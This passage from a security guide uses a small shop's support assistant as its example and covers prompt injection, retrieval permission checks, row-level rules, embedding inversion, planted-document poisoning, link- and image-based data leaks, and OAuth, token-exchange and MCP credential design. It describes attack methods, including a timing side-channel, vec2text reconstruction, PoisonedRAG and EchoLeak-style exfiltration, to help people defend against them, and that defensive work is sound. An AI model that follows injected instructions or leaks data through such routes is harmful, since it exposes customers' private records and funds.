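Differences between test scenarios probably explain part of the gap. In an extreme case, an attack might always work in five of 100 scenarios and never work in the rest. The overall success rate would then be 5% after either one attempt or 100, while the formula predicts more than 99% after 100. A shop whose assistant resembles one of the five would still be at high risk. An attacker may also refine each attempt after a failure. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack.

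Some recent results are much better for defenders. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which all 6,000 emailed attempts to extract a secret from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 failed. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. Willison still would not use such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

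How often attacks succeed depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards. Opus 5 later resisted every attack across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If attacks through the support mailbox failed as consistently, the shop would have much less to fear from strangers, but it would still need access limits to guard against the model's own mistakes.

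Repeated attempts do not help an attacker get past a correctly written policy check. If the lookup tool can return only the sender's orders, the thousandth email has no better chance of reaching another customer's record than the first. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly noted that an attacker can eventually guess a four-letter password by trying all 456,976 combinations, but to defeat many other computer protections, the attacker has to find a programming error or wait for the hardware to fail.

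### Design patterns for agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six designs that place limits on an agent outside the model. All six aim to prevent untrusted text that the agent has read from triggering actions with harmful side effects, though they achieve this to different degrees.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Cause a wrong choice from the list, if it is in the request |
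| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the inputs to those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no; code or another model combines the answers | Falsify the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools never reads untrusted text; a model without tools reads it, and ordinary code passes the results along under variable names | Corrupt the content behind a variable |
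| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the untrusted data | Corrupt the content that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The application removes the user's text once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query, but not the wording of the reply directly |

CaMeL, a research system from Google and ETH Zurich, is an example of code-then-execute.

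Plan-then-execute is a poor fit for the support assistant because it relies on the request itself being trustworthy. The shop's requests come from strangers, so a hostile email could produce a harmful plan. For a customer service chatbot, the researchers suggest the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns instead. They also require that either the customer authenticates or the system blocks access to other customers' data for the whole session.

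In the shop's version, the model reads the kettle email and selects "damaged item" with an order number. Code checks that the order belongs to the sender and applies the refund rules. The model then writes the reply from a new request that contains only the checked result. The hidden text in a forwarded notice never reaches this last step, so it can't add an image to the reply. But if the customer also asked whether she could keep using the kettle's base, the reply would not answer that question.

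### What the limits cost

That lost answer illustrates the main objection to strict limits, which is that people use agents because they can handle requests nobody planned for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss, and their patterns deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. They argue that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, even as detection improves. Developers should therefore ask which narrower agents can do useful work while resisting attack.

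Their ten case studies support this reply unevenly. An email and calendar assistant loses little usefulness, because its choice of actions rarely needs to depend on what strangers write. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, since it can no longer read the query results and decide whether they are sufficient. A coding agent restricted to trusted documentation becomes much less useful. The researchers based these judgements on hypothetical designs and did not measure how many tasks each design completes.

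The reply is convincing for the support assistant's lookups, because most customers write about their own orders and staff can handle exceptions such as a man asking about a gift that his wife ordered. The reply is weaker for an assistant whose users expect it to do almost anything. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools, and suggests starting with a narrow purpose and expanding access as evidence accumulates.

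Theory shows which routes are open to attackers, but not how often anyone tries them. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites figures from the security company Check Point, whose detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts. At that rate, a kettle shop receiving 500 emails a day would face about 200 attempts in 40 days. But the figure comes from one vendor's detection system, and the shop may attract far fewer attackers than the organisations Check Point monitors.

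The cost of each limit also varies between businesses. Suppose the shop issues 3,000 refunds a year and an employee takes two minutes to approve each one. At $25 an hour, the approvals cost $2,500 a year, which is more than the $960 the shop expects to lose through wrong refunds. Approving every refund would make sense only if it also prevented enough deliberate theft. A cap enforced in code costs little to run, so the shop could set one and have staff approve only the refunds above it.

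## Limiting which data the application can read, keep and send

The model cannot leak a record that it never received, so limits on data are most useful early in the process. To answer the email about the cracked kettle, the application searches for help articles, looks up the order, keeps copies of much of what it handles and sends a reply. Limits can apply at each of these steps. Suppose the shop has also added some staff-only notes and old support cases, which contain other customers' words, to the search index so that the assistant can see how staff resolved similar complaints.

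### Checking permissions during the search

Most retrieval systems split documents into passages and convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The application converts the customer's question in the same way and retrieves the passages with the closest numbers. Closeness indicates how relevant a passage is, not whether the customer is allowed to read it.

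In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) measured how often such a search returns passages the user is not allowed to see. They gave three fictional tenants (customers who share one system) 100 documents each, then ran 300 queries in which a user from one tenant asked about another tenant's documents. Without a permission check, 98–100% of the queries returned at least one forbidden passage, and with the check none did. They also ran 90 queries containing prompt injections. Without the check, 62–80% of these retrieved forbidden passages. None did with the check, because the wording of a query cannot change the permission rule. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search. The queries asked for forbidden material on purpose, so 98% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. The check should also block all forbidden passages in other systems, provided that users' identities and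 the labels on documents are correct.

The shop can filter before or after the search. Suppose the application requests five passages about cracked kettles, and a search of the whole index ranks them like this:

| Rank | Passage | May this customer read it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another customer's cracked kettle | No |
| 2 | Staff note on suspected kettle fraud | No |
| 3 | Public article on damaged goods | Yes |
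| 4 | Another customer's complaint, with a street address | No |
| 5 | Another customer's refund | No |
| 6 | Her own earlier case about the same kettle | Yes |

If the filter runs before the search, the search ranks only the passages she may read, and the model receives both. If the filter runs afterwards, it discards four of the top five results, and the model doesn't receive her own earlier case, in which staff may already have promised a replacement.

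Late filtering can also leak information. If a search page requests five results and displays one, a customer can tell that four hidden passages match her words, and she can try other words to work out what they are about. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) checks permissions before ranking because even the order of the results can reveal information. A bug in a late filter is worse, because the store has already returned the forbidden text and nothing else keeps it from the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 defences for retrieval systems, cites an experiment in which searching first and filtering afterwards exposed forbidden passages in 86.1% of queries.

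Late filtering loses more useful results as the index grows. When Arceo and Narsing tested it, the share of relevant passages that reached the top five fell from 100% in an index of 100 passages to 10% at 1,000 and 0.2% at 50,000, even though the system fetched five times as many passages as it needed.

An early filter can still apply outdated permissions, because it often reads a copy of them. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes a service that checks permissions during each search, using permission data it collected when it indexed the documents. Suppose the shop's index copies permissions every day at 2 a.m. At 9 a.m. a manager notices that the fraud note is open to everyone and restricts it. The assistant could keep quoting the note to customers for 17 hours. To prevent this, the shop could send permission changes to the index immediately, or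 check with the original system before releasing a sensitive passage.

Ordinary code should make these access decisions where it can. Liu and colleagues describe an AI filter that inferred what users could access from their roles. Its F1 score, which falls when requests are wrongly allowed or wrongly refused, was 0.89 over 389 queries. A simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

### Row-level rules and shared indexes

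Next, the application looks up the order with the restricted tool, which requests only this customer's orders. The tool's database account can still read every record, so a bug in the tool could expose any of them. A row-level rule moves the restriction into the database. For each run, the application's code sets the customer's number, and the database returns only rows with that number. The faulty lookup that matched the first few characters of an email address would then return only this customer's records.

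In the PostgreSQL database, a table with row security switched on but no rules returns no rows, which is a fail-safe default. But the rules typically do not apply to the table's owner, and they do not cover operations on a whole table, such as emptying it. The assistant should therefore connect through an account that owns no tables and has no permission for those operations.

*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compares filtering in application code with filtering in the database engine. A bug in the application's filter leaked another tenant's data in about two of 1,000 queries (0.2%), while filtering in the engine leaked none. At that rate, a shop that handles 500 emails a day would average one leak a day.

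Row-level rules also need complete data. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) examined a database agent in use and found that more than three quarters of the rows in one busy table had no tenant recorded. The agent could not see those rows, which was safe but unhelpful. A rule that checked the tenant on each row also returned records that the business had marked as deleted elsewhere. The shop could make the same mistake by marking a cancelled order as deleted but leaving its item lines in place, each with a valid customer number.

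Even a correct access rule can leak data through query timing. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, built a hospital database of a million invented patients and limited each doctor to one clinic's patients. For speed, PostgreSQL may use an index to find every row that matches a query before applying the rule. Applying the rule takes time, so a query that matches a hidden row runs slightly longer than one that matches nothing. A doctor could therefore time a query to learn whether any patient's social security number lay in the lower half of the possible range, then keep halving the range to find one number among a billion in about 30 steps. The attack recovered 99.99% of the million numbers in two and a half hours.

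To stop the attack, the researchers sorted the index by clinic first and rewrote the rule so that the database could use that index. After both changes the attacker did no better than guessing, but either change alone left the attack fully effective.

This attack would be very hard for a customer who emails the support assistant, because she cannot write database queries and the model's delays would obscure the timing. The danger is greater if the shop gives staff a tool in which the model writes its own queries, because anyone who steers the model can then query the database almost directly.

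Shared search indexes can also leak information through relevance scores. Suppose the shop rents its search from a help-desk company that keeps many shops' passages in one index. In common text-search software, relevance scores depend on how many documents contain a word, including documents the searcher isn't allowed to see. Espiritu and Cash used those scores to recover hidden words. Giving each shop its own index removes the shared statistics and prevents a forgotten filter from returning another shop's passages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends such separation for the most sensitive material but notes that it duplicates data. The help-desk company could reasonably keep old cases in separate indexes and let shops share one for the public manuals of products they all sell.

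### Embeddings reveal their text

The embeddings need secure storage even though they are only numbers, because an attacker who steals them may be able to recover the original text. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) recounts that early research recovered unordered sets of words from embeddings. In 2023, a method called vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in its best reported setting. With vec2text, one model guesses the text behind a stolen embedding. The attacker's program then converts the guess into an embedding and compares it with the stolen one, and a second model uses the difference to revise the guess. The program repeats this until the match stops improving.

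Those results were for older embedding models. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted vec2text to two current commercial services and tested it on 800 texts in each of five categories. Every text was 60 to 80 characters long, and the attack was allowed up to five revisions. The table gives the share of texts the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

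| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| GTR-base (older, open) | 11.1% | 14.8% |

Training the attack on OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which many attackers could afford. The health-related texts may have been easier to reconstruct because many follow stock phrasing, such as questions about symptoms. The researchers trained each attack only once and did not measure how often it recovered names or numbers, so the table doesn't show how likely an attacker is to recover a particular customer's details. The table also doesn't cover long emails. But a delivery note such as "Leave at the side gate; key is under the blue pot by the back door" has only 66 characters, and even an inexact reconstruction could help a burglar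 find the key.

The shop should therefore give embeddings the same access rules, encrypted backups and deletion dates as the text. Disguising the numbers is less dependable. One proposal multiplies every embedding by a secret factor, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling the embeddings to a standard length. In work that Liu and colleagues review, a form of encryption that preserves distances did better, reducing the overlap between recovered and original text from 83 to 12 on a 100-point scale. They also describe indexes that kept "deleted" embeddings, from which an attacker could still recover text, until someone rebuilt the index.

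### Documents that outsiders can write

Permission checks keep the shop's secrets from readers who shouldn't see them. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that these checks do not protect readers from indirect prompt injection, because hostile instructions can sit in a document that everyone is allowed to read.

A planted document can mislead the model without containing instructions. Suppose the shop adds its public product questions and answers to the index, and someone posts several answers falsely claiming that the shop refunds cracked kettles without asking for a photo. The model may repeat this to customers as policy. The refund rules in code would still prevent improper refunds, but staff would have to deal with customers who had received a false promise.

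PoisonedRAG, which *TRIS* (2026) calls the first systematic demonstration of this attack on LLM applications, succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted texts per question. Part of each text resembled the expected question, so that the search would find it, and the rest supported the attacker's chosen answer. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) uses the same set-up with collections of 2.7 million and 5.2 million Wikipedia passages. A large collection offers little protection, because the planted texts only have to rank among the top few search results for one question. If the application retrieves five passages, five planted texts can take up all of them.

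Filters that look for planted text have worked well except against attackers who adapt to them. Among the studies that Liu and colleagues review, one guard caught every attack and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless inputs, but a document detector missed up to about 96% of planted documents when the attackers knew how it worked. *RAGSentinel* (2026) plausibly explains that attackers can adapt because they write the text, and so control every feature of its wording that a filter might examine.

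The shop has more control over who can write. If only staff can edit the help library, and code limits searches on policy questions to that library, the planted answers about kettles cannot get into a reply about refunds. This requires a source label for each passage, stored in a separate field that outsiders cannot edit. A label in the text the model reads is much weaker, because the model may ignore it.

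Restricting who can edit articles does not help when an employee pastes a customer's email into one. A second employee should review each change in the plain text that the model will receive, because the formatted page may hide some of it.

### Memory, logs and other copies

Some assistants save facts from earlier conversations, and a fact learned from one customer can later turn up in another's reply. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, labels each memory with its audience, meaning the people present when the system recorded it. The application may use a memory only if everyone in the current conversation belongs to that audience:

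**current readers ⊆ audience of the memory**

The symbol ⊆ means that the first group is entirely within the second. A summary made from several memories gets the intersection of their audiences. If the assistant combined the kettle complaint with another customer's, only the shop would belong to both audiences, so the assistant could not use the summary in either customer's conversation.

Liu tested the rule on 10,000 simulated histories. Without it, 82% of the texts assembled for the model contained forbidden memories, compared with none of 200,000 when the rule was applied before ranking. The rule also helped the system find more of the permitted memories, because forbidden ones no longer took up places. Like the restricted lookup tool, the rule fails if an attacker forges a sender's address.

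Memories also go out of date. Suppose the shop used to give refunds of up to $200 for cracked goods without requiring a return, and has lowered the limit to $50. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems on changes like this, where a new rule forbade what the old one had allowed. Two of the systems, one with a non-default setting, returned both rules and always ranked the withdrawn one first. Across nine models, agents using these systems took the forbidden action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts reduced the figure only to 37.2%, because nothing in its input showed which rule was outdated. A filter that removed withdrawn records at the memory store reduced it to zero.

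That filter works only if someone marks the old rule as withdrawn. When Shen and colleagues described the change in ordinary prose, the best system recorded it in six of nine scenarios, and three systems never did. Staff at the shop should therefore explicitly mark the $200 rule as withdrawn.

The model provider also receives copies of customer data. The kettle case takes four requests to the model, for the lookup, the refund, the reply and the end of the loop, so the provider receives the customer's email four times and her order record three times. When the shop asks about retention, it should check whether saved conversations and records kept to detect misuse have different deletion dates. The shop can also send less data by having the lookup tool return the item, price, delivery date and refund status but not the street address. The provider then cannot receive the address through the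 lookup, and the model cannot copy it from the lookup result into a reply.

Caches, which save answers for reuse, need the customer's identity in the lookup key. Otherwise, when two customers ask "Where is my order?", the second could receive the first customer's delivery details.

Logs are easy to overlook because they exist to help the programmers. At 500 emails a day, a log kept for a year holds 182,500 emails, compared with 15,000 if the shop deletes them after 30 days. Anyone who can read the log can read those emails, regardless of the database's access rules. But if the shop deletes logs very quickly, an investigator would lack the older records needed to trace a hostile delivery note that lay dormant for weeks. The shop might keep the list of tool calls for a year, but keep the full text for a shorter period and let fewer people open it.

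### Controlling what goes out

The shop can control where the contents of the model's reply go by fixing the recipient in code. It can also use a network rule to limit the application's server to the few services it needs, so that a compromised tool cannot contact any others.

Links and images need their own rule because a web address can carry data, as in the example of the scammer's delivery notice. An image can send data without the user clicking anything, as happened in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot.

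OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted websites only partly prevents data leaks through web addresses. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so an address that starts on a trusted site can end on the attacker's. OpenAI also found that strict lists produce frequent warnings, which may train people to click through them. ChatGPT instead loads an address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already seen that exact address on the public web. Otherwise, it tries another site or warns the user. OpenAI claims protection only against quiet leaks through the address itself, and the page at a known address may still be false or hostile.

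The support assistant can follow a stricter rule because it needs very few links. Its code can remove all images and web addresses from the model's draft, then insert approved links, such as the returns page, from a fixed list. Plain text alone is not enough because many mail programs turn written addresses into clickable links.

Redaction, which removes sensitive details from text, is a useful addition but misses a great deal. A pattern can recognise a card number, but not "the house opposite the station with the green door". Liu and colleagues tested a guard that removed any run of eight words copied from a protected document. Without it, models copied long passages in 64–89% of cases under ordinary retrieval. The guard reduced exact copying to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions and adapt each to the last answer still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model,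 because the model paraphrased them. In another study, a filter blocked requests for private data in English but allowed leaks on 7.5% of Arabic queries and 17.5% of Swahili ones.

### When permissions are already too broad

All of these checks enforce the permissions that the shop has set, which may be careless. If someone once shared the folder of supplier contracts with the whole company, the checks will let a staff assistant show them to any employee. The mistake may have been harmless for years because nobody knew where to look, but a search by meaning finds the contracts when an employee asks what the shop pays for kettles.

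A strong objection to relying on permission-aware retrieval alone is that the permission data may be wrong. Liu and colleagues found that claims of zero leakage are often based on the assumption that this data has no errors, and that some defences failed when only 5–10% of the labels were wrong. Better filtering can't fix this, because the filter has no independent record of who should have access.

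The shop has to clean up its file permissions and records before it indexes anything sensitive. It should look first for files open to everyone, public links and groups that still include former staff, and give each folder an owner who can say who needs access. It should add a customer number to any record that lacks one, or leave the record out of the index. The shop can then test the result by searching from an ordinary employee's account for salaries, contracts and other customers' names.

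The shop doesn't have to clean all its data at once. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) recommends a setting that gives the indexing program access only to selected sites in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. The shop could start with its public help articles and add each old case only after it has the right customer number.

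## Giving the application an identity and credentials

A service can limit a customer to her own records only if each request identifies the customer it concerns. The support assistant's payment key doesn't identify the customer, because the assistant uses the same long-lived key for everyone. Developers usually choose this design because it is quick. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, observes that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get an agent working.

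### What a shared key costs

The payment service can't apply a separate limit to each customer when the assistant uses one key for all of them. If a developer also copies the key into a script that corrects accounting errors, the payment log records both programs' refunds under one account. The shop then can't cancel a key stolen from the script without also stopping the assistant. DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is* lists the same faults in a shared service account, an account that belongs to software instead of a person.

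A key also doesn't show who is using it. NIST points out that any person or program with a copy of the key can call the service, and that developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a purchasing assistant whose developers, short of time, reuse a service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the assistant's authority, contracts renewed at outdated prices and altered supplier bank details. A narrower credential would have prevented the changes to bank details, because a purchasing assistant has no need to edit them. But if the assistant's job included renewing contracts, preventing the bad renewals would also have required a rule about prices. Bradshaw therefore wants each agent to have a named sponsor and a bounded mandate as well as a credential.

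### From sign-in to refund

A stronger design uses OAuth 2.0, a 2012 standard that lets an application get limited access to a person's account without learning the password. The application receives an access token, a credential that gives its holder specific permissions on a specific service. (Access tokens are unrelated to the tokens of text that a model processes.) The kettle refund would take five steps.

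1. **The customer signs in.** The assistant's first reply contains a link to the shop's sign-in page. She enters her password there, and the assistant never receives it.
2. **She consents to named scopes.** A scope is a label for one kind of access, such as reading orders or requesting a refund. The page should also show the order concerned, so that she can decline if someone forged her address and she never asked for a refund.
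3. **The application receives a token for her.** The shop's authorization server, the program that issues tokens, includes only the scopes she accepted. This token still covers all six of her past orders.
4. **The application exchanges it for a narrower one.** Its code sends the authorization server the customer's token and proof of the application's own identity, and requests a token for the payment service alone. The server checks that this application may act for her and issues the new token.
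5. **The payment service checks the new token.** It verifies the signature, audience, scope and expiry time, and refuses the refund if any of them is wrong.

The fourth step follows RFC 8693, a standard for token exchange that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in January 2020. Darinor (2026), in *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, highlights two of its fields, `sub` for the person and `act` for the program acting on her behalf. The token for the kettle might contain the following fields, some of which come from related standards.

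| Field | Value for this refund | Use by the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The shop's authorization server | Find the public key that verifies the signature |
| `sub` (subject) | Customer 48213 | Confirm that the order is hers |
| `act` (actor) | Support assistant | Confirm that this application may issue refunds |
| `aud` (audience) | Payment service | Refuse tokens meant for other services |
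| `scope` | Issue a refund | Refuse any other operation |
| `authorization_details` | Order 7719, at most $40 | Refuse other orders and larger amounts |
| `exp` (expiry) | 10:15, 15 minutes after issue | Refuse the token from then on |
| `jti` (token number) | A unique number | Refuse a second refund with the same token |

The customer can request a refund, but only the shop can authorise it, so the payment service needs both her identity and the assistant's. Her identity limits the refund to her own orders, and the assistant's determines whether the assistant may issue refunds at all. The order number and amount supply the task limit from the intersection rule.

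An OAuth scope is usually too coarse to express that last limit. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, supplies the `authorization_details` field, and NIST describes the extension as a response to concerns about static, coarse scopes. Ordinary code has to check the order and the amount before they go into the field. If the application copied them unchecked from the model's output, a hostile email could lead to a valid token for the wrong refund.

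RFC 8693 also permits impersonation, in which the new token contains the customer's identity but no `act` field, so the payment service can't tell the assistant from the customer. To ensure that both names appear, the shop has to configure its authorization server to include the actor and its services to reject tokens without one.

### Keeping secrets out of the model's text

The model doesn't need any of these credentials to do its work. If a developer pasted the payment key into the system prompt, an attacker might send an email that gets the model to repeat the key in a reply. The model provider would also receive the key with every request.

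A broker avoids this by holding or obtaining credentials in a program separate from the model and attaching them to approved requests. The model outputs a refund call containing only an order number and an amount. The policy check compares the call with the shop's rules. If the call passes, the broker obtains the token, attaches it and sends the request to the payment service. The broker removes any credentials from the response before the application shows it to the model, because error messages sometimes repeat the request that caused them.

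The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a broker that issues a new credential whenever an agent starts a task. The broker compares each request with a permission ceiling, the most that the application may ever grant. If the shop's ceiling capped refunds at $50, no email could lead to a credential for a $500 refund. But the ceiling is the same for every task, so the shop still needs the policy check to limit this refund to $40 on one order.

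The shop's payment company may accept only fixed, long-lived keys, as many outside companies do. If so, the broker can verify the 15-minute token itself and then attach the key. Keeping the key in one program makes it easier to guard and replace. It also makes the broker an attractive target, so the shop should run the broker on a separate machine that few employees can reach.

Hiding a key doesn't prevent its misuse. If an attacker gets an improper refund request past the policy check, the broker attaches the key to the request, and the attacker receives the money without ever seeing the key.

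### Proving which program is asking

In the fourth step, the application had to prove its own identity to the authorization server. If it uses a password in a configuration file, the shop has only moved the long-lived secret. Workload identity removes the stored secret by identifying a running program from facts about how and where it runs.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) and its companion software, SPIRE, are widely used to give software an identity. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the standards and practices that could apply to agents. At the shop, an administrator would first register details that identify the support assistant, for example the software package it runs from and the system account it runs under. When the assistant starts,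 it requests an identity from a SPIRE process on the same machine. That process checks with the operating system which program is calling, compares the result with the registration, and supplies a signed identity document. The document often lasts about an hour, and SPIRE replaces it before it expires. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* combines this kind of check with token exchange, so that an agent can prove what it is and then obtain a token for one user's task.

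Workload identity protects the shop against impostors, such as a copy of the assistant on someone else's server. If an attacker steers the model through a hostile email, the same program is still running, so the assistant's identity document stays valid.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic identity and access control* (2026) goes further and ties each agent's identity to claims such as the signature of its current code and model. A service would check these claims at every critical operation, so it could refuse an agent that someone had altered after it started. The shop could sign its own code, but because it rents its model, it would depend on the provider to confirm which version had produced a given refund call.

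### How long a stolen credential works

If someone steals a 90-day key on its first day, the shop is exposed for up to 129,600 minutes, which is 8,640 times longer than with a 15-minute token. The ratio is the same for a theft at a random moment, when the thief would have an average of 45 days with the key or seven and a half minutes with the token.

The difference in damage may be much smaller. Suppose a thief can make ten lookups a second with a token that reads every customer record. The thief could copy 9,000 records in 15 minutes and all 200,000 in about five and a half hours, well within the 90-day key's lifetime. A token restricted to the kettle customer exposes one record however long it lasts. The shop would gain more from narrowing a broad credential than from shortening its lifetime, although it should do both.

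Short credential lifetimes also fail if a thief can get replacements. Many OAuth applications hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for getting new access tokens, and whoever steals it can keep getting them. The shop should store refresh tokens as carefully as the payment key. In 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Salesloft's Drift chat application to access other companies' customer data.

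A short expiry also limits how long a revoked token keeps working. If the shop revokes a token, a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting it until it expires. With 15-minute tokens, that takes at most 15 minutes. However, refunds then depend on the authorization server, and will stop if it is down for longer than the current tokens last.

**Binding a token to its holder.** Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an IETF standard from 2023, ties a token to a private key held by the application. The application creates a pair of keys, one private and one public, and the authorization server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the application sends a short message containing the time, the address and the type of request, signed with the private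 key. The payment service checks the signature against the fingerprint. A thief who copies the token from a log can't use it, because they can't sign the message. NIST expects DPoP to mitigate many kinds of token theft. DPoP doesn't protect against a thief who takes over the assistant's server and can use the private key there.

**Replacing keys that remain.** For a service that accepts only fixed keys, the shop can create a second key, switch the broker to it, confirm that nothing still uses the old key and then cancel that key. Doing this every day instead of every 90 days would cut the longest time a stolen key could be used from 90 days to one. When several scripts share a key, staff tend to put off replacing it for fear of breaking a script they have forgotten. When the key is kept in one broker, a program can replace it automatically.

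### MCP's rules for tokens

The shop may connect the assistant to its order database and payment service through MCP servers. Booth and colleagues note that MCP mainly uses OAuth to authorise agents' access and follows the draft of OAuth 2.1, which combines the older standard with its later security advice.

The protocol's June 2025 version divided the work of authorization between client and server, and the November 2025 version kept that division. An MCP server publishes the name of the authorization server that issues its tokens. The client requests a token from that authorization server and must name the MCP server as the intended audience. The MCP server must check that each token it receives was meant for it, and reject any other. To call another service, it must obtain a separate token and must not pass on the client's.

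Passing the token on would undo the audience check, although it would be simpler. If the order server forwarded the assistant's token to the payment service, the payment service would have to accept tokens meant for the order server. Any other program that received such a token, including an MCP server that a developer downloaded from an unknown author, could then use it to request refunds. The payment log would also leave out the order server, because the forwarded token identifies only the assistant and the customer. NHIMG, a site about software identities, similarly advises that each service in a chain should verify which program is calling and make a fresh decision about the user and the action.

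With token exchange, the order server trades the incoming token for one whose audience is the payment service. Under RFC 8693, the new token can contain the whole chain, with the order server as the current actor and the assistant nested inside as an earlier one. But under the standard, services should base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as informational. A compromised program at the start of the chain would therefore appear in the log, but services wouldn't refuse the request because of it. Darinor says nobody enforces the delegation chain yet. A proposed specification called Transaction Tokens would carry the context of the original request along the chain and help ensure that each handover narrows the authority.

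MCP's rules have gaps that matter to a small shop. Authorisation is optional, and the rules for it are written for servers that clients reach over HTTP, the protocol of the web. A server that runs as a local program on the same machine takes its credentials from settings that the operating system passes to it, and developers often put a long-lived key there. MCP also lets a server ask the user for more information during a task, a feature called elicitation. A hostile server could use it to ask for a password and then impersonate the user. NIST notes that the protocol includes a specific warning against using elicitation for sensitive information.

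### As the user, as itself or as both

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems with companies, has sought public comment on whose name an agent should act under. In the center's February concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how to handle authority that an agent exercises "on behalf of" someone, and how to bind the agent's identity to a human's. They received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

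The simplest option is to let the agent use the person's own account, as many coding assistants on employees' laptops do. Existing services need no changes, and the agent can never do more than the person could. But this makes it hard to establish afterwards what happened. In Darinor's example, a web page steers an agent into exporting a customer list at 2 a.m., and the logs record a legitimate employee running a legitimate export. The agent also inherits all the employee's permissions, most of which its task doesn't require. *The new frontier of authorization, authentication, and security* (South, 2025) recommends replacing this kind of impersonation with delegated authority. The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, published the whitepaper in October 2025.

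Others start from the agent's own identity. SpruceID, a company that builds digital identity software, argues that agents need one because current practice relies heavily on OAuth processes in which a person approves each interaction. That is a real obstacle for work that runs with nobody present. But an assistant that serves every customer under its own name alone needs permission to read all 200,000 records. The shop then has the confused deputy problem again, even though the credential now identifies the assistant more clearly.

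In its August post, NIST recommends that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them.

For the kettle refund, the combination is clearly better because the payment service needs both names. A nightly job that retries failed refunds runs with no customer present, so adding a customer's name would make the log misleading. That job should run under its own identity, with access only to the list of failed refunds, and a named employee should be responsible for it. Separate rules for these two kinds of work would resolve much of the disagreement.

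Agents that keep working long after the person has left remain a difficult case. The customer approves a refund at 10:00, and by 15:00 the agent may have switched tools or handed part of the work to another agent. A reader's comment under NIST's August post describes how each authorisation along the way can be valid while the work as a whole drifts from what the person agreed to. Asking the customer again at each change is a poor remedy. NIST warns of consent fatigue, which it compares to attacks that flood people with sign-in prompts until they approve one. It mentions having a person approve a plan once, before the agent starts, as a possible compromise.

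If a customer gives her shop password to a shopping agent, the shop can't easily tell that software is sending the messages. NIST says work on credentials that would bind such an agent to its user is still at an early stage.

### Standards and proposals

Every part of the kettle refund except the MCP connection can use published specifications that predate the current wave of agents. The newer proposals mostly concern chains of agents and access across company boundaries.

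| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | IETF standard, 2012 |
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | IETF standard, 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests; DPoP | IETF standards, 2023 |
| SPIFFE | Established open specification, maintained outside the IETF |
| MCP authorisation | Published by the MCP project; follows OAuth 2.1, which was still a draft in February 2026 |
| Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), for programs that call each other across systems | Emerging standard |
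| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, through which a company's sign-in service vouches for a user to another application | Emerging standard |
| Transaction Tokens | Proposal under development |
| Identity tied to the agent's code and model | Industry proposal |

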